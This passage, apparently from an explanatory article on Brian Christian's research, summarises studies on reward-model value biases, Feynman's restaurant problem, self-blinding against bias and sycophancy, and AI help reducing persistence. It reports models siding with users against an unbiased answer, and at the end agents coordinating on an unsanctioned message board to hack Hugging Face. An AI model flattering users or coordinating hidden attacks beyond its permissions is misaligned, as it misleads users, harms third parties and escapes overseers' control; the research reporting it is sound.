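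Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more rigorously in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR. They used two broad dimensions of value from psychology: agency, which covers individual achievement and freedom, and communion, which covers bonds with others. Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each. The team had the same ten reward models score these words as answers to 54 slightly differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

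When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "friends" higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect value and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The averages differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

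Llama-based models favoured agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models. Both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The team also tested five moral values, including care, with less clear results. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family of models scored the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst.

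### Comparing two base models

To find out where the difference came from, the team went back to the language models. In theory, RLHF multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how much it counts, then rescales the results to add up to one. The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one therefore recovers the reward, apart from a constant and a change of scale. The same calculation for any two language models gives the reward that would have turned one into the other, even if nobody trained them that way.

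In practice the ratio misbehaves for tokens that neither model would ever use, since two tiny probabilities can differ by an enormous factor. So Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. If the first model gives a token probability p and the second gives it q, the score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

If p is 0.02 and q is 0.60, the second model uses the token thirty times as often, and the score is about 1.05. If p is 10⁻⁹ and q is 10⁻⁷, the ratio is larger, at a hundred to one, but the score is almost zero because the token is too rare in both models for anyone to notice the difference. As a check, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the score picked out all ten. A version weighted by q alone did equally well, but the team preferred to weight by the average of p and q because swapping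 the two models then reverses the ranking.

Among the more than 85,000 tokens shared by a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked first in the change from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion, and the gap mostly grew with model size. That result rests on one prompt and two words, but the team also found the wider agency and communion pattern in the probabilities of a small model from each family, both after instruction training and straight after pretraining. This finding is the main reason the title includes the word "pretraining".

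### Training on identical data

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained themselves. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and gave both the same preference data and settings, so any difference at the end had to come from the base models. They repeated the exhaustive token search after every thousand training steps.

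When the team trained on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start and then narrowed. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining. The team then varied the amount of data, using a second dataset, and found that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap and that the choice of dataset mattered little.

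Even that figure has exceptions. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion more than the Gemma-based one did, and training it on over 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others. A large gap also remained between the "love" and "freedom" models, though their developer had trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. But the developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its values, so this case is weaker evidence about the effect of the amount of data than it seems.

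Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They used a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models trade off competing values during training. Values shifted most early on, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback data or the training method.

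Other studies place the decisive stage later. After pretraining, developers usually train a language model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it on preferences. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models' stances on topics such as abortion were largely fixed by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and that popular preference datasets barely changed them afterwards. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) follows one open model, Olmo 3, through every stage of training and finds large changes in both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. These studies measured language models' answers, so they do not contradict the reward model experiments, but they weaken the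 claim that pretraining settles a model's values.

How long a value lasts also seems to depend on how developers try to change it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Llama model to side with Democrats or Republicans on survey questions, to varying degrees, and then tried to undo the change. More supervised fine-tuning on an even mix of opinions brought every copy back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. DPO, which learns from comparisons between answers, left the copies nearly as partisan as before when given the same mix, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing opinions. Christian's reward models also learned from comparisons, which may partly explain why their base models had such a lasting influence.

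## Studies of human and machine judgement, and the return to Berkeley, 2026

During his doctorate Christian also went back to a question from *Algorithms to Live By* about how long someone should keep trying new things before settling for the best so far. Feynman had answered a version of it in the late 1970s, at a Thai restaurant in Glendale, California. His friend Ralph Leighton could not decide whether to order the ginger chicken, his favourite so far, or something that might be better. Feynman turned the choice into a mathematical problem and solved it, but never published the solution. Leighton kept the handwritten notes, which remained a puzzle for decades.

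Michael Gottlieb, who has posted a facsimile and partial transcription of the notes on his website, shared the originals with Christian, Griffiths (Christian's collaborator since 2006) and the psychologist Evan Russek. In *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies* (2026), the three reconstructed the problem and proved that Feynman's solution is the best possible.

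### Feynman's restaurant problem

The paper replaces dishes with restaurants. A visitor has a fixed number of nights in a city where each restaurant has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The visitor learns a restaurant's quality on the first visit, and it never changes. Each night the visitor chooses between a new restaurant and the best one so far, aiming for the highest total quality over the stay. The 37 per cent rule for hiring does not apply, because the visitor can go back to earlier restaurants, knows how quality varies in the city, and cares about every meal.

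Feynman's rule is to keep trying new places until one beats a threshold, then return to it every night. With n nights left, counting tonight, the threshold is √n/(√n + 1).

The two-night case shows where this comes from. Suppose the best restaurant so far has quality b, which is above average. Going back both nights gives a total of 2b. A new restaurant gives ½ on average tonight, and tomorrow the visitor can choose the better of the two. The new place is worse with probability b, in which case tomorrow's meal is worth b. Otherwise it is worth (1 + b)/2 on average. The expected total is therefore ½ + b² + (1 − b²)/2, or 1 + b²/2. This equals 2b when b is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, so the visitor should try somewhere new only if the best so far is below that.

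On longer stays, the threshold falls every night, so a visitor who is undecided tonight will settle tomorrow for the best restaurant found so far. Finding the threshold therefore only requires comparing going back on all n nights, worth nb, with trying one new place and then eating at the better of the two, worth ½ + (n − 1)(1 + b²)/2. Setting these equal and solving for b gives Feynman's formula. With ten nights left, the threshold is about 0.76. On the last night it is 0.5, the average quality of an unknown restaurant.

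Christian and his co-authors also solved the problem for cities where restaurant quality is distributed differently. A long search is worthwhile only where some restaurants are exceptional. If the average quality is 50 in every city, a visitor with ten nights left should hold out for a score of 76 in Feynman's city, where scores run from 0 to 100. Their formulas raise that threshold to about 105 in a city where most restaurants are poor and a few are superb, and lower it to about 64 where most are fairly good and none is outstanding.

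### What people do

To see how people handle the problem, Christian and colleagues recruited 2,520 Americans online and assigned each one an imaginary city for a stay of 7, 14 or 28 nights. Participants first saw 84 sample scores to give them a sense of how quality varied there. They earned a bonus in proportion to their total score.

A visitor on a 28-night stay has less than one chance in a hundred million of reaching the last night without finding an above-average restaurant, so ordinary play would reveal almost nothing about late decisions. The team therefore secretly capped the quality of new restaurants for part of most participants' stays, which gave those participants a reason to keep exploring.

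People's thresholds fell in a straight line as the share of the stay remaining shrank, whereas the optimal thresholds follow a curve. The slope was the same for all four patterns of restaurant quality and all three lengths of stay. People adjusted the height of the line to the city in the right order, being choosiest where a few restaurants were superb and least choosy where none was. Someone with seven nights left should behave the same way whether the stay began that night or three weeks earlier, but participants were choosier when it had just begun.

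They also explored more in the first few nights than the straight line predicts. Two earlier studies of similar tasks had found straight-line thresholds without this extra exploration, but their participants played many times. Christian and colleagues suggest that people facing the problem only once may be reluctant to commit to the first place they try.

None of this lowered people's scores much. Those whose restaurants the team had not capped scored nearly as well as the optimal rule would have, and some of the shortfall came from inconsistent choices rather than a poor strategy. This fits Christian's view that shortcuts can be sensible once the effort of thinking is taken into account. The high scores also reflect the design of the task, since the best straight-line rule does almost as well as the optimal one in all four kinds of city. It is still unclear whether people would do as well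 where a straight line is a poor approximation.

The model also leaves out boredom. Under Feynman's rule, once Leighton decides the ginger chicken is good enough, he orders it at every remaining meal and enjoys it just as much each time. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that real diners tire of a dish, enjoy novelty and are influenced by other people. Their participants clicked on a grid of scores, so they had little reason to want variety.

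### Asking a model to forget

A fair decision sometimes depends on ignoring a fact, such as a job applicant's race. People are bad at this. For example, once they know how something turned out, they can't reliably say what they would have predicted. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested whether language models do better. Researchers can delete an applicant's race from a prompt and run the model again to see what it would have decided without that fact, which they can't do with an employer who already knows it.

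Christian and Matan Mazor, also at Oxford, took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, from a dataset that researchers at Anthropic had published. "Yes" was always the answer the person would want. They wrote eight versions of each decision, one for each combination of two genders and four races, to make 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts mentioned neither race nor gender and referred to the person as "they". The original dataset had flaws that could be mistaken for bias in the models tested on it. In one scenario about military recruits, the wording changed with the recruit's race. Christian and Mazor rewrote the prompts so that only race, gender and the necessary grammar varied.

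They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and measured the answers in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", where zero means an even chance. Mentioning race and gender moved Qwen's answer by 1.34 logits on average, enough to turn an even chance into 79 per cent, and GPT-4.1's by 3.85, enough to turn it into 98 per cent. These figures do not measure how many decisions changed, because a model that is almost certain can move by several logits and still give the same answer. Part of the movement was systematic, with both models favouring Black people and Qwen also favouring women.

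Telling the models to ignore race and gender partly reduced these preferences, but moved their answers further from those they gave without that information. An instruction not to discriminate raised the average error to 2.48 logits for Qwen and 4.85 for GPT-4.1. Asking what the model would have decided if it did not know the person's race or gender raised the error to 5.46 for Qwen and 9.24 for GPT-4.1. For one scholarship, GPT-4.1 had slightly favoured men of every race, but when asked to answer as if it did not know, it favoured women by a wider margin.

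Some of Qwen's extra error may be due to wording, because Christian and Mazor wrote the opening phrase of its answers and used a different phrase in some conditions. They did not do this with GPT-4.1, and its error also rose.

In the same conversation, they then gave the model a version of the scenario with race and gender removed and told it to consider only that version. The preferences for particular groups were no longer statistically significant, but with the original also in view, the errors were still 3.81 and 7.25 logits.

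### Consulting a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a language model can put a question to a copy of itself that has not seen the original prompt. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for doing this. Qwen used the tool 30 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 24 per cent when told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when told simply not to discriminate. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in its prompts to the copy, though it often revealed the gender by writing "he" or "she".

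Because the models' own prompts were unreliable, Christian and Mazor wrote correct ones and showed each model the blinded copy's answer. Both models nearly always adopted it. Their errors fell below the original level, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

Unsurprisingly, a model does better when it is given the answer it is supposed to reproduce. A company that can reliably remove race and gender could do so before sending the prompt to the model, without paying for a second call. The method would be more useful if models could select what to hide on their own, but these two did that only some of the time. Christian and Mazor note that hiding information can also be the wrong approach, because a fair decision sometimes requires knowing more about a person.

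### Siding with the user

They also applied the method to sycophancy, using 60 disputes over things like dirty dishes and inheritances. Every prompt contained both people's full accounts. The prompts for each dispute differed only in which account came first and which one the user claimed as "my side", so a model judging on the merits should have backed the same person each time.

On average, Qwen's support for a position was 16.1 logits higher when the position was the user's own, and GPT-4.1's was 9.3 higher. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority. Instructions barely reduced Qwen's bias. GPT-4.1 improved somewhat under two of them, but when told not to be sycophantic it overcorrected and sided against the user by 5.9 logits on average.

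In the blinded version, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters. Showing the models the blinded copy's verdict reduced sycophancy far more than any instruction, but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy had sided with the user, and 76 per cent when it had not. Qwen showed a similar gap.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had seen an unbiased answer and overrode it in the user's favour. That may be too strong. A model that treats the copy's verdict as one opinion to weigh against its own would produce the same pattern, because its own opinion already leans towards the user. The overrides show that the bias can survive a direct correction. They are easy to spot because the prompt to the copy and the copy's reply are in plain language.

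Both models are well behind current models, and Christian and Mazor scored only single-word answers. The study therefore provides little evidence of how a newer model would behave if it could reason at length before deciding.

### AI help and persistence

An assistant can also fail people by giving them exactly what they ask for. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomised trials with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University led the work. Christian is the second of five authors, and Dumbalska, one of his Oxford supervisors, is the third.

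Two of the trials used fraction problems and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admissions test. About half the participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, but they earned a fixed fee and knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so the team treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

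In the two fraction trials, people solved more problems than the control group while they had the assistant. On the last three problems of every trial, the assistant group solved fewer than the control group, as the table shows (d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations).

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group v. control | Skipped: AI group v. control |
|---|---|---|---|
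| Fractions | 305 | 57% v. 74% (d = −0.45) | 20% v. 11% (d = 0.27) |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% v. 77% (d = −0.20) | 10% v. 7% (d = 0.10, not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% v. 89% (d = −0.42) | 8% v. 1% (d = 0.42) |

The first result probably overstates the effect. The team excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the assistant's answers, so more of them may have stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, the team based exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took without help. The drop in performance shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

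Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second trial, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted quick answers may have been less motivated from the start.

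The word "hurts" in the paper's title also needs careful reading, because the control group had just done all the earlier problems themselves. Part of the gap may be due to practice the AI group missed rather than a loss of ability they already had. Liu and colleagues themselves stress lost practice. They also suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The trials did not test either explanation. Annoyance is another possible explanation, since the AI group lost something far more useful than the control group did. In the second and third trials the control group also lost a sidebar, but it held only solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips.

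Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the trials cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use. They also tested only an assistant that gave complete answers on request. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Hamsa Bastani and others, in which help from GPT-4 during maths practice lowered high school students' later unaided scores. A version designed to guide the students did less harm.

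### Other papers and the return to Berkeley

Liu and colleagues argue that AI developers should look beyond users' immediate satisfaction. They cite Christian's solo 2025 essay, *Computational frameworks for human care*, from an issue of the journal Dædalus on the social science of caregiving.

Brian Christian's website lists several other group projects from 2026. With Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and two others, he wrote *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. *CogGym* is a step towards comparing human and machine cognition on a large scale. With seven others, including Stephen Casper and Natasha Jaques, he wrote *AI epistemic risks*, which covers emerging evidence of those risks and the mechanisms behind them.

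In 2026 Christian became a Research Fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. That July, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Christian has since written about the incident in a piece his website lists as *An unexamined cause of the OpenAI Hugging Face hacking incident: Its binary performance metric*.
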